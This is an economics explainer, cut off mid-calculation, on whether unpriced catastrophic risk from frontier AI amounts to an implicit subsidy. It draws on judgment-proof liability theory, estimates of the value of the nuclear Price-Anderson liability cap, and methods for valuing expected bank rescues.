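# The implicit subsidy to frontier AI from unpriced catastrophic risk

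## What is an implicit subsidy, and does an unpriced risk count as one?

An implicit subsidy is a benefit that a firm receives because nobody charges it for a cost that other people bear or a guarantee that they provide. No budget records it as a payment. Economists have applied the idea to coal, nuclear power and large banks. It now comes up for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An AI system might contribute to an accident or an attack that costs many billions of dollars. If its developer would not pay for all of that damage, and pays nobody in advance for bearing the rest, then other people bear part of the cost of building frontier AI. The subsidy is the size of that part, in dollars per year.

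Economists disagree about whether an unpriced risk should be called a "subsidy", but they disagree much less about how it works, which is easier to see first in an older industry.

### A plant whose owner could not pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is the standard treatment. It includes the example of an electric utility with a net worth of $200 million and a nuclear plant where a serious accident would do about $1 billion of harm. Shavell gives no probability for the accident, but if it is 1 in 1,000 per year, the expected loss (the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability) is $1 million a year. If the plant also has a minor leak once every ten years, at a cost of $1 million, the leaks add only $100,000 a year. About 91% of the total expected loss then comes from an accident that most of the utility's managers will never see. Economists use the term "tail risk"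 for the part of a risk that comes from rare and very large losses.

Most of the $1 billion would fall on people who do not own the plant. That makes it an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an online essay by an economist, uses the example of a noisy bakery. A few neighbours can reach an agreement with the baker, perhaps accepting the noise in return for free bread, but a bakery whose smoke covers a city cannot strike a deal with every resident. One remedy in that case is a Pigouvian charge, a tax equal to the external cost, an idea that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920.

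*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists catastrophic risk among AI's possible externalities, along with higher electricity bills and lost jobs. Catastrophic risk is an unusual externality because, unlike smoke, which does damage every day, a catastrophe does none in almost every year. In the meantime, third parties bear a chance of loss, like an insurer who has collected no premium.

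Liability law should make the utility bear the $1 billion cost by requiring it to compensate everyone it injures. But the utility is a company, and its shareholders have limited liability. As Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) explain in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, someone who pays $100 for stock risks only that $100. Victims can therefore collect only from the utility's assets and any insurance it holds, which together are its collectable resources. A firm that cannot pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof. On Shavell's analysis, the uninsured utility has the same reason to avoid a $1 billion liability as a $200 million one.

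Such a firm takes too little care. Suppose better inspections would cost $300,000 a year and halve the chance of the accident. They would cut the expected loss by $500,000, so they are worthwhile. But the utility has only $200 million to lose, so the inspections would save it only $100,000, and it declines them. In general, a firm spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L, where L is the full loss. Under strict liability, where a firm is liable for harm whether or not it was careless, a risk-neutral firm minimises x + p(x)y, where y is its assets. The firm spends too little on care when y is smaller than L, and nothing when y is small enough.

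The utility also builds too often. It builds the plant whenever its benefit exceeds x + p(x)y, but the plant is worth building only if the benefit exceeds x + p(x)L.

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Taking reasonable care therefore removes its liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. Shavell shows that this stronger incentive leads some firms to take efficient care even when their assets are worth less than the harm they could cause. But a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents it still causes, so it has no reason to count them when deciding how much of the activity to undertake.

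It is less clear than this suggests which rule leads firms to take more care. Shavell assumes that care takes effort but does not reduce the firm's assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, assumes that care costs money and finds that firms then take more of it under strict liability than under negligence. Safety work at an AI company involves salaries, computing time and postponed sales, so the later assumption seems to fit better.

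### The accounting

One identity holds all of this together:

Subsidy = expected external loss − what the firm expects to pay

To see where the difference comes from, write L for the harm to outsiders, D for the damages the firm would legally owe, and P for what it would in fact pay. With E for the probability-weighted average over a year,

E(L) − E(P) = [E(L) − E(D)] + [E(D) − E(P)]

The first bracket is the legal gap, the part of the expected loss for which the law would not hold the firm liable. The second is the asset gap, the part for which the firm would be liable but could not pay. Both are in Shavell's footnotes, though not under these names. The table below gives the amounts for the utility with no insurance. The right-hand column assumes that a court would find fault in half of all serious accidents.

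| Dollars per year | Strict liability | Negligence, fault in half of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Expected external loss | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Legal gap | 0 | 500,000 |
| Asset gap | 800,000 | 400,000 |
| What the firm expects to pay | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Subsidy | 800,000 | 900,000 |

The table holds the chance of an accident fixed, though by Shavell's argument it would change with the liability rule. Moving from negligence to strict liability closes the legal gap completely but reduces the subsidy only from $900,000 to $800,000, because the other $400,000 of the legal gap becomes asset gap. If a firm cannot pay what it already owes, increasing its liability mostly moves the shortfall from the legal gap to the asset gap.

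If the utility bought another $800 million of insurance, accident victims could collect in full, and the subsidy would disappear because the utility would pay for the risk through a premium of at least $800,000 a year. Shavell explains why the utility probably won't do this. If someone with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm, seven-tenths of their premium for full cover would go toward the $70,000 they would never have had to pay. A risk-neutral firm in that position buys no insurance.

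Going without insurance amounts to a subsidy only where the loss would fall on others and nobody charges the firm a premium in advance. A company with $50 billion in reachable assets and no policy, facing the same $1 billion accident under strict liability, would pay for the damage itself. Shavell notes that a risk-neutral party rich enough to pay is indifferent between buying fair insurance and going without. Similarly, a factory owner with no fire cover who loses the factory has lost the owner's own money. Where the loss would fall on others, the premium need not go to an insurance company. If a state fund covered the losses the utility could not pay and charged it $800,000 a year, taxpayers would still bear that risk, but the utility would be paying them to do so.

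Full insurance does not completely solve the problem either, because of moral hazard, which means that a firm has less incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. An insurer can check whether the utility has installed a safety device and price the policy accordingly, but it may not know how well the utility trains its operators. In Shavell's model, a firm that must hold full cover from an insurer who cannot observe its care takes no care, and would usually have taken some if its own assets were at stake. So the subsidy can fall to zero while the accident becomes more likely, because the identity measures who pays for the risk and not how well anyone controls it.

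### Four quantities under one name

People who estimate a "subsidy" of this kind may be measuring any of four things.

- The expected loss left with others is the quantity in the identity, the probability-weighted harm that victims or taxpayers would absorb.
- The insurance premium avoided is what an insurer would charge to cover that same loss, and it is normally higher, because an insurer adds its expenses and a risk load (a margin for uncertainty and for the capital it must hold).
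- Cheaper borrowing, the measure familiar from large banks, is the interest a firm saves because its lenders expect the state to rescue it, so it tracks what creditors believe and may bear no relation to the harm that outsiders would suffer.
- The value of a government guarantee is what a private party would demand for making the promise that the state makes, so it leaves out every victim whom the state would not repay.

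The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2006* treats a loan guarantee as a subsidy to the borrower even if the government never has to pay, because the borrower pays less interest than lenders would otherwise charge for its risk of default.

These figures overlap, so adding them together would count the same risk more than once. One can also be large when another is zero. A developer that no government would rescue has no borrowing advantage but may still leave the public with an enormous expected loss.

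### The quarrel over the word

The longest-running dispute about this vocabulary concerns fossil fuels. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) speaks of an explicit subsidy when a fuel sells for less than it costs to supply. It speaks of an implicit subsidy when the price leaves out the harm that the fuel does: climate damage, deaths from air pollution and, for road fuels, congestion and accidents. The efficient price of a household fuel, on this approach, is

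(supply cost + environmental cost) × (1 + general rate of consumption tax)

and the total subsidy is the distance between that and the price people pay. The IMF's *Fossil Fuel Subsidies* page works through a made-up case. Diesel retails at $0.35 a litre, costs $0.50 to supply and does $0.60 of outside harm. The explicit subsidy is $0.15. The implicit subsidy is $0.63, which is the $0.60 of harm plus $0.03 of consumption tax on it.

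*Underpriced and Overused* (Black, Celniak and colleagues, 2025) estimates that global fossil fuel subsidies in 2024 included $725 billion in explicit subsidies (0.6 percent of GDP) and $6.7 trillion in implicit subsidies (5.8 percent). Whether nine-tenths of the total counts as a subsidy therefore depends on the definition. IISD's *Fossil Fuel Subsidies Explained* gives $921 billion for the same year. Skovgaard's *The devil lies in the definition* seeks to explain why the IMF and the OECD, another international economic body, define subsidies so differently, with the IMF counting environmental harm and the OECD keeping to a more conventional definition.

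Trade law defines subsidies much more narrowly. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, a subsidy exists only if a government or public body makes a financial contribution (or supports incomes or prices) and someone benefits from it. American trade law follows the same pattern. Financial contributions include forgone tax revenue and "potential direct transfers", such as loan guarantees. The WTO report mentions a government's failure to make firms bear their externalities as a possible implicit subsidy, but notes that the agreement appears to exclude that whole category. The agreement also restricts only subsidies that are specific to certain enterprises or industries, while limited liability is available to practically any company.

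By that test, a frontier AI developer that runs a risk without being charged for it receives no subsidy, at least while governments take no action on the risk. A statute committing the state to pay for damage above some limit would come much closer to being a subsidy.

Critics object that the IMF's usage assumes a baseline without stating it. Rossetti, in *IMF's focus on pollution subsidies is misleading*, argues that governments do not tax pollution by default, so there is no exemption to call a subsidy. McKitrick (2016), in *Global Energy Subsidies*, finds that treating unpriced externalities as subsidies gives "especially misleading results". Even the Carbon Tax Center, which campaigns for carbon taxes, calls the IMF's presentation a "blunder". *Not all fossil fuel subsidies are created equal* counters that unpriced climate damage "may well qualify", depending on one's definition, which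 is fair but a weak defence. Black and colleagues say they use the term for convenience, and that readers can speak of underpriced external costs if they prefer.

Of the two parts of the AI subsidy, Rossetti's objection has more force against the legal gap than against the asset gap. The legal gap does depend on a contestable baseline, because calling it a subsidy requires arguing that the developer ought to answer for harm for which no court would hold it liable. The asset gap needs no such argument, because the law already sets the baseline when the developer owes money it does not have. Limited liability is arguably part of the baseline too for a bank that lends to the company, since the bank knows that shareholders can lose only their stake and can charge for that risk. That argument is weaker for accident victims, who never agreed to lend the company anything.

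In another of Rossetti's examples, you have rubbish that would cost $10 to dispose of and would do $1,000 of damage if it leaked. You dump it on your neighbour's drive, and the neighbour pays the $10. Rossetti thinks most people would say the neighbour has subsidised you by $10, while the IMF would say $1,000. The example separates what the firm gains from what others lose, both of which get called a "subsidy". It is a poor model of catastrophic risk, though, because the public cannot remove that risk by paying a small sum.

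The utility example shows the difference. Under strict liability, the utility leaves $800,000 of expected loss with strangers each year. If it were charged for the whole risk, it would buy the $300,000 inspections it now skips, which would cut the expected loss to $500,000. Its total cost would then be $800,000 instead of $200,000. The missing charge is therefore worth $600,000 to the utility but costs everyone else $800,000, and the remaining $200,000 benefits nobody. If AI developers are also skipping cheap precautions, the identity overstates their gain in the same way, but it still gives the correct figure for the risk the public bears.

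Rossetti also objects that an untaxed risk may still be controlled, since governments also regulate. This is easy to answer, because any reduction in risk from regulation lowers the expected loss, and only the remaining loss enters the identity.

### Benefits that developers do not capture

AI's spillovers include benefits as well as harms. When a developer sells access to a model, some of the results, such as a medical discovery or a technique that rivals copy, benefit people who never paid for them. A full account should arguably set these gains against the uncharged risk. The WTO report makes a similar point about subsidies in general, that a definition based on benefits should also consider "the other side of the ledger", where taxes and regulations impose costs on the same firms.

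Deciding whether society should want more or less frontier AI requires weighing the unpriced risk against the benefits that developers aren't paid for. The gross subsidy alone therefore doesn't prove that AI is a net loss. Nobody has shown that these benefits are smaller than the risk, and they could easily be larger. Customers already pay for a good deal of AI's usefulness, so that part doesn't belong in the comparison.

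But subtracting a developer's unpaid benefits to others from its unpriced risk is a poor guide to how carefully it should behave. Suppose the utility's electricity gave its region $5 million a year in benefits that the utility could not charge for. The inspections would still cost $300,000 and prevent $500,000 of expected harm, and the utility would still decline them. Paying it for the benefits would not change that decision unless the payment depended on the inspections. The benefits do affect how much care is worth taking when safety work delays a useful product, because outsiders lose benefits during the delay. That is a reason to measure both the benefits and the risk, but a product's benefits do not justify leaving its risk unpriced.

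### Developers would die too

The last objection is that if AI killed everyone, it would also kill the people who built it. They already bear the risk, so on this view there is little externality to correct, and a developer who continues anyway must be mistaken about the danger.

The developer's own people do bear part of an extinction risk, and that part is not external, but it is very small. Black and colleagues value a death in the United States at $7.8 million in their pollution estimates. Suppose a decision to train a new model adds one in a million to the chance of human extinction. At that value, the added risk costs the chief executive $7.80 and a company of 5,000 people $39,000. It costs some 340 million Americans about $2.7 billion, before counting anyone abroad or any later generation. The company's people therefore bear roughly one part in 68,000 of the American total. Even if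 the chief executive valued survival at a thousand times the official figure, the personal cost to weigh against the new model's potential earnings would be only $7,800.

Competition weakens even this restraint. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* describes how a firm that slows down risks being overtaken by a rival, and how a worker who quits expects to be replaced, so each can think the catastrophe about equally likely whatever they do. One reader of the essay objected that a chief executive, unlike a worker, controls a whole company's resources, and that one who wants to live and believes the danger is near should surely use them for something else. This objection seems right for a developer far ahead of its rivals, but it is less convincing where several firms are closely matched.

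If developers are simply mistaken about the risk, the problem is ignorance rather than a missing price, and better research may do more about it than any tax. But the two can easily occur together, because a developer who would not pay for most of the harm has little reason to find out that it has underestimated the risk.

Extinction is the wrong case for testing the accounting identity. It belongs to existential risk, the chance of human extinction or permanent collapse, after which nobody could be compensated and "what the firm expects to pay" has no meaning. The identity is built for catastrophic risk, which means losses of at least billions of dollars, or many deaths, from one event after which courts and insurers still function. In such an event, the developer's shareholders and employees would share much less of the victims' fate than they would in an extinction. If an AI-assisted attack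 blacked out a region for two weeks, the developer might go bankrupt and its shareholders might lose their whole investment, but most of its engineers would find other jobs. Any money victims recovered from the bankruptcy would already be in the identity as payment.

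## How did economists price the nuclear industry's liability cap?

The utility in Shavell's example stopped paying for an accident when its assets ran out. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets the limit for real American reactor owners by capping what the nuclear industry owes the public after an accident. Since the 1970s, economists and government agencies have tried to estimate what that cap is worth, and their answers range from about $3,000 to $60 million per reactor per year. Some of the spread comes from mistakes, and much of the rest from how little anyone knows about the worst accidents.

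### Who pays after a reactor accident

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance for damage to the public. The premium for a site with one reactor averaged about $1.1 million in 2025. If the damage exceeds $500 million, every reactor owner in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme. These "retrospective premiums" add up to about $15 billion of coverage.

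The Congressional Research Service calculates in *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) that a 5 percent surcharge brings the total to about $16.3 billion per accident. The industry's liability ends there. Congress would then decide whether to provide more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

Owners also have to give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to reactors licensed up to the end of 2065, and a covered reactor keeps its protection for as long as it operates.

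No American accident has exceeded the first layer of coverage. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million. The three-reactor disaster at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011 has cost the public more than $90 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at a combined $47.8 billion. Congress or the victims would have to cover the remaining cost of more than $42 billion.

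### From a loss curve to a price per reactor

To price the cap, an economist estimates how likely accidents of each size are, multiplies the part of each loss above the cap by that accident's probability, and adds up the results. These estimates are usually made per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. Here is an invented example with a cap of $16 billion.

| Damage | Chance per reactor-year | Damage above the cap | Expected loss above the cap |
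|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $20 billion | 1 in 1 million | $4 billion | $4,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 10 million | $84 billion | $8,400 |

The total is $12,400 per reactor-year, or about $1.2 million a year for America's 94 operating reactors. If expected losses make up 70 percent of an insurer's premium, the cover that owners avoid buying would cost about $17,700 a year for each reactor.

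Real accidents can be of any size, so economists replace the rows with a curve. *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) fitted its curve to two numbers. The first was the insurer's expected payout. Owners paid about $400,000 a year per reactor for the first $160 million of cover, and deducting 30 percent for the insurer's expenses and profit implied an expected payout of $280,000. The second was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate that the chance of a worst-case accident, with $10 billion of damage, was 8 in 10 million per reactor-year.

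They assumed that losses follow a log-logistic distribution, in which the chance of damage greater than L (in millions of dollars) is

P(damage > L) = 1 / (1 + e^(a + b ln L))

Two numbers are enough to fix a and b. The expected loss above the cap is then the area under this curve between the cap and the worst case:

Subsidy = ∫ P(damage > L) dL, from L = cap to L = worst case

Dubin and Rothwell estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor-year when the cap was $560 million, and at $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

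### Two corrections

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment also titled *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, made the first correction. Dubin and Rothwell had treated the insurance policy as covering only accidents with total damage below $160 million, but it pays the first $160 million of any accident. Part of the premium therefore already pays for catastrophes, which lowers the estimate of catastrophic losses in the rest of the curve. The correction reduced the estimated subsidy to $13.3 million for the period before 1988 and $2.3 million afterwards.

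In a doctoral dissertation, *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, Horst (2006) then found an error in both papers. They left out the factor b/L, which converts a probability density over the logarithm of damage into a density per dollar of damage. The factor is roughly 1/800 at $1 billion of damage, so omitting it has a large effect. With the factor restored and every other input unchanged, Horst gets about $33,000 per reactor-year before 1988 and $3,000 afterwards.

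The arithmetic supports Horst. Solving the two equations gives a ≈ 2.6 and b ≈ 1.24, which imply a chance of roughly 1 in 35,000 that an accident exceeds the old $560 million cap. The average excess in such an accident is about $1.2 billion, and multiplying it by that probability gives $33,000.

The earlier results also imply implausibly frequent accidents. Neither paper counted damage beyond $10 billion, so with a $7 billion cap, an accident could add at most about $3 billion to the subsidy. Even if 30 percent of the $2.3 million per reactor-year is the insurer's margin, that estimate requires an accident above the cap at least once in about 1,900 reactor-years, or every 19 years in a fleet of 100 reactors. The $22 million estimate requires one every two years.

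The largest estimate in the debate came from the Energy Information Administration, the statistical arm of the US Department of Energy, which in 1992 valued the subsidy at $3.05 billion a year for the whole industry. *Is the Price-Anderson Act a Subsidy?*, an advocacy fact sheet from the Safe Energy Communication Council, cites that figure as a government finding, and Grist, an environmental magazine, gives it as roughly $30 million per reactor. But the agency relied on Dubin and Rothwell's results, as the fact sheet notes, so its figure is no more reliable than theirs. At Horst's corrected figure of $3,000 per reactor per year, a hundred reactors would receive a total of about $300,000 a year.

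### The government's own estimates

Other official work did not depend on that curve. In 1975 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, used the premiums of the day to estimate what the extra insurance would cost without the limit. The Safe Energy Communication Council converts that estimate to between $317,000 and $403,000 per reactor in 2001 dollars. In 1983 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the limit was significant enough to count as a subsidy, but did not try to quantify the subsidy.

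In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* estimated the subsidy from the cap without using insurance premiums. It took accident probabilities from an engineering study of the Surry plant in Virginia and damage from a model of a release near Philadelphia, valuing each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. The estimated subsidy was about $600,000 per reactor-year, less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant.

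The printed inputs do not produce the published figure of $600,000 a year. An accident that costs $500 billion and happens 3 times in 100 million years has an expected cost of $15,000 a year, a fortieth of that figure. Reaching $600,000 would require an annual probability of about 1.2 in a million. That is close to the once-in-a-million-years limits that the office took from the engineering study, so the printed probability may be the mistake. The office warned against reading its figure as a precise estimate.

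| Estimate | Basis | Dollars per reactor-year | Price year |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Accounting Office (1975) | Premiums of the day | 317,000 to 403,000 | 2001 |
| Dubin and Rothwell | Premium plus $10 billion worst case | 60 million, then 22 million after 1988 | 1985 |
| Energy Information Administration (1992) | Dubin and Rothwell's result | about 30 million | 1991 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | Same, with insurance terms corrected | 13.3 million, then 2.3 million | 1985 |
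| Horst | Same, with density also corrected | 33,000, then 3,000 | 1985 |
| Horst | Revised models, $500 billion worst case | 1.2 to 5.1 million, then 1.0 to 3.4 million | 1985 |
| Congressional Budget Office | Engineering study, $500 billion accident | 600,000 | 2006 |

### Why the answers still differ

Correcting the mistakes still leaves the estimates far apart. Horst's own figures differ by a factor of several hundred or more, depending on the worst case assumed.

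Insurance premiums are part of the problem, because the price of a low layer of cover contains almost no information about the risk of the largest accidents. In the invented example above, the first $500 million of insurance has an expected cost of $50,550 a year. If the $100 billion accident were ten times as likely as assumed, at 1 in a million a year, that expected cost would rise by only $450, too little for an underwriter to notice, but the subsidy would rise from $12,400 to $88,000.

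The method also assumes that insurers know the true odds. Heyes, writing alone in the magazine Regulation (2002), denied that they do and called this "symmetric ignorance". He rejected the precision of both published estimates, including his own, and guessed that the subsidy might be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. That range is hard to reconcile with his earlier estimate of $2.3 million per reactor-year. A large reactor generates roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the earlier estimate comes to about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour.

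Engineers' probability estimates also vary, though less. *Capping Environmental Liability* (Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 2000) collects published estimates for the most severe accident at a Canadian reactor. They range from under 1 in a million to 11 in a million per reactor-year, and the highest comes from an author who considered it a lower bound.

The estimated subsidy depends most on the assumed cost of the worst accident. Heyes and Liston-Heyes priced Canada's C$75 million cap under ten scenarios. With the probability of the worst accident held at one in a million, raising its cost from $1 billion to $100 billion increased the subsidy from C$0.67 million to C$164 million per reactor-year. Making a $10 billion accident ten times as likely increased the subsidy by only 11 percent. These dollar figures are doubtful because the published probability density seems to lack the same factor that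 Horst restored. Including it reduces the expected loss above the cap in the $10 billion, one-in-a-million scenario from C$10.3 million to about C$58,000. Even after this correction, raising the worst-case cost to $100 billion increases that loss to about seven times as much.

Much of the difference between estimates comes from which harms they count and how they value them. Dubin and Rothwell's $10 billion covered only property damage. A study for the Atomic Energy Commission in the early 1960s, which Horst cites, assumed 45,000 deaths and 100,000 severe injuries, but reached a total of only $40.5 billion because it valued a death at $300,000 of lost earnings and an injury at $100,000. With the Congressional Budget Office's values for death and injury, the same casualties and property damage would come to about $490 billion, twelve times as much.

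### What owners give in return

The industry has long denied that the cap is a subsidy. In 2002 Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, told a Senate subcommittee that the cost of Price-Anderson cover was already included in the price of electricity. Heyes replied in Regulation that the price does include the cover owners buy, but the subsidy lies in the losses above it. The economist Benjamin Zycher also defended the cap, arguing that no subsidy exists until an accident exceeds the limit. Heyes answered that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed.

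A better argument for the industry is that the Act compensates victims in exchange for capping owners' liability. Victims get money without proving fault, from a pool much larger than most single companies could provide. After Three Mile Island, insurers were advancing living expenses to evacuated families within days.

Whether the public gains from this bargain depends on what would replace it. Horst argues that the realistic alternative is ordinary bankruptcy, not the full liability that critics usually compare with the cap. If a reactor did $20 billion of damage and its uninsured owner had $10 billion in reachable assets, victims could collect $10 billion under ordinary liability and $16.3 billion under Price-Anderson. In a $100 billion accident, most of the loss would go unpaid under either system. AIER (2026), a free-market institute, still wants Congress to repeal the Act, but unless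 owners then bought far more insurance, repeal would mostly change the reason losses go unpaid, from the legal cap to owners' limited assets.

Horst's comparison also implies that the cap is worth no more to an owner than the profit from keeping the plant open, because the owner would close the plant if full liability made it unprofitable. The expected loss to the public can exceed that profit.

The bargain looks worse as an incentive to take care. In the same $20 billion accident, the owner at fault would pay about $166 million in retrospective premiums, while under ordinary liability it would lose its whole $10 billion. The prospect of losing an expensive reactor is also a strong reason for care, but that loss does not grow with the harm to the neighbours. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, found that larger retrospective premiums would give owners more reason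 to install safety systems quickly.

The pooling also does not cover losses above the $16.3 billion cap, which no one pays for. In the invented example, an owner's promise to contribute to other owners' accidents costs about $17,000 a year, more than the $12,400 of uncovered loss. The first amount does not offset the second, because the promise pays for damage between $500 million and $16.3 billion, and each owner receives the same cover from all the others in return.

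The pool may also be worth less than its face value. Koplow (2011), in *Nuclear Power*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, pointed out that reactor owners could spread their payments over about seven years. Discounting those payments at 12 percent, Koplow valued the pool, then $12.7 billion, at about $8.5 billion. That rate is high, and at 5 percent the value would be about $10.6 billion. The risk that owners would default is harder to dismiss, because a major accident might hurt every nuclear company at once, and one company was then the sole owner of 12 reactors.

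Another defence of the cap, published on the economics website Econlib (2016), is that full compensation would lead too many people and businesses to settle near reactors. That might be a reason to pay victims less than their full loss, but not to charge the owner less, since the owner could pay the difference to the state.

### What carries over to AI

The basic calculation works for any industry, including frontier AI, but most of the nuclear inputs have no counterpart there.

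The biggest difference is that no statute caps an AI developer's liability. Economists therefore have no single figure to subtract, because the legal gap and the asset gap both vary with the company and the accident. The accident itself may widen the asset gap. Horst observes that if a firm's assets are all in one plant, an accident that destroys the plant also destroys the firm's value. A developer that depends on future sales of the model that failed could lose its value in the same way. Because these gaps vary, the cap in a nuclear-style scheme for AI, which some people have proposed, could leave victims with more or less than they would collect today, so the scheme would not simply copy an existing subsidy.

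AI also lacks a comparable accident record. Even for nuclear power, 100 reactors running for 40 years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly chance above about 1 in 1,300 per reactor, so estimates near one in a million have to come from engineering models. Five AI developers operating for five years without a catastrophe would rule out only a yearly chance above about 11 percent per developer. Past safety is also a poorer guide to the next AI model, because developers replace their leading models within months, while a reactor changes little from year to year.

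Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of a serious accident without relying only on past accidents, because they know how a reactor is built. They model the accident as a sequence of failures, estimate the chance of each one and combine the estimates. AI has no accepted model of this kind, and some of the most worrying cases depend on what a malicious user decides to do. Insurance premiums would not provide the missing estimate either, since a policy covering a developer's first few hundred million dollars of losses would give as little information about the largest losses as the nuclear policies did.

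The most useful part of the nuclear work for AI is probably the Canadian grid of scenarios, despite its faulty levels. Heyes and Liston-Heyes calculated the subsidy for each combination of several probabilities and worst cases, so readers who disagreed about the danger could find the row closest to their own view.

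## How is the value of an expected bank rescue measured, and does the method fit AI?

A statute sets a nuclear operator's liability cap, but a large bank's implicit subsidy comes from its lenders' belief that a government would repay them if the bank failed. Economists estimate the value of that belief from interest rates, credit ratings and share prices. These methods work tolerably well for banks, but most of them have little to measure at a frontier AI developer. Even if they worked there, they would miss the largest part of the developer's subsidy.

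### Why an expected rescue lowers interest

Lenders charge a risky borrower extra interest to make up for the chance of losing money. The IMF (2014) writes this extra interest, called the credit spread, as

credit spread = q × [p × S + (1 − p) × L]

Here q is the chance that the bank gets into distress during the year, and p is the chance that the government then steps in. Lenders lose a share S of their money if the government steps in and a larger share L if it doesn't.

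Suppose a bank owes $100 billion and has a 2 percent chance of distress each year, in which case its lenders would lose 40 percent of their money if nobody rescued it. Lenders who expect no rescue charge 0.8 percent for this risk, or $800 million a year. If they think a full rescue is 75 percent likely, they charge only $200 million. The bank therefore saves $600 million a year, which is 0.6 percentage points, or 60 basis points. It keeps that money in years when nothing goes wrong, while taxpayers bear an expected cost of $600 million a year.

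Lenders had good reason to form this belief. *The implicit subsidy of banks* (Noss and Sowerbutts, 2012) points out that in the 2008 crisis, state support heavily diluted shareholders' stakes in British banks, but people who had lent to some of the failed banks lost nothing.

The belief also changes how banks behave, which makes the guarantee's value harder to measure. If the bank in the example takes more risk and its chance of distress rises to 3 percent, its lenders charge 0.3 percent with the guarantee and would charge 1.2 percent without it, so the guarantee is worth 90 basis points. Comparing the bank with a prudent one, which would pay 0.8 percent without a guarantee, puts the value at only 50 basis points.

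### Comparing large banks with small ones

The simplest method assumes that only large banks can expect a rescue, and compares what they pay to borrow with what small banks pay. The IMF found that large banks in advanced economies paid about 25 basis points less on average between 2003 and 2013. In the United States, large banks paid more than small ones for most of that period, and some people concluded that American banks received no subsidy.

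That conclusion rests on comparing unlike banks. Large American banks had more debt relative to their capital than smaller ones did, and they issued longer-term bonds. When the IMF compared them only with smaller banks that had similar levels of debt, the large banks did have an advantage.

Large companies can also borrow more cheaply for reasons unrelated to a rescue. Siegert and Willison (2015), in *Estimating the extent of the 'too big to fail' problem*, describe a study in which the five largest American banks borrowed 41 basis points more cheaply than smaller banks between 1985 and 2009. Large companies outside finance had an even bigger advantage over their smaller peers. Among A-rated companies, however, the advantage of size was 16 basis points greater for banks than for non-financial companies, which is harder to explain without an expected rescue.

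Another study in their review avoids the problem by comparing two kinds of account at the same bank. Jacewitz and Pogach looked at American accounts with a minimum balance of $25,000, which deposit insurance covered, and accounts with a minimum of $100,000, which exceeded the insurance limit. Banks pay more interest on the uninsured accounts, but between 2006 and 2008 this premium was 39 basis points smaller at the largest banks than at other banks. The gap disappeared when the insurance limit rose to $250,000 in 2008. Better service or more branches can't easily explain the gap, since both kinds of account came with them.

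### Converting credit ratings into basis points

Rating agencies often give a bank two grades, one for its own strength and a higher one that includes the chance of outside support. An economist can value that support by comparing the spreads that borrowers with each grade typically pay. If the spread is 1.2 percent for the bank's own grade and 0.95 percent for its supported grade, the support is worth 25 basis points.

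*The "Too Big to Fail" Subsidy in Canada* (Palhau Mora, 2018) applied this method to Canada's seven largest deposit-taking institutions. Moody's had raised their ratings by two or three steps because it expected public support. The paper used prices from about 1,500 bonds to estimate that those steps were worth 26 basis points in 2017. The estimate based on S&P's ratings was 22 basis points. The six banks in the group together saved an estimated C$1.5 billion to C$1.7 billion a year on unsecured wholesale debt.

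The estimate depends heavily on which period's interest rates the economist uses. Palhau Mora's estimate for 2008 is 22 basis points with average rates from 2007 to 2017, and 78 with rates from the peak of the crisis. Noss and Sowerbutts used each year's rates for four British banks. Siegert and Willison calculate that this implies an advantage of 630 basis points in 2009, when two of the four were already receiving explicit government support.

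Ratings are also only the agencies' opinions, but a bank borrows more cheaply whenever investors believe them, even if no government would have rescued it.

### The guarantee as an option

The third method treats a rescue as a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. It builds on the economist Robert Merton's 1974 model of risky debt.

Take a bank with debt of 90. In a year its assets will be worth 60 with probability 5 percent and 120 otherwise. Ignore interest for simplicity. In the good state the lenders get their 90 and the shareholders keep 30. In the bad state the lenders would get only 60, so a government that guarantees the debt must add 30. The guarantee is therefore worth

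0.05 × 30 = 1.5

which is 1.67 percent of the debt, or 167 basis points. It works as if the bank had the right to sell its assets to the government for 90, a right worth using only when they have fallen below that price.

The 5 percent in this calculation should be a risk-neutral probability, which is the probability that market prices would imply if investors cared only about average returns. Real investors pay extra for protection against losses that come in bad times, so the risk-neutral probability of a disaster is usually higher than its actual frequency.

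If 5 percent is the actual frequency, the bank's assets will be worth 117 on average. Suppose investors will pay only 114 for them today, because of the risk. The risk-neutral probability π of the bad state then solves

60π + 120(1 − π) = 114

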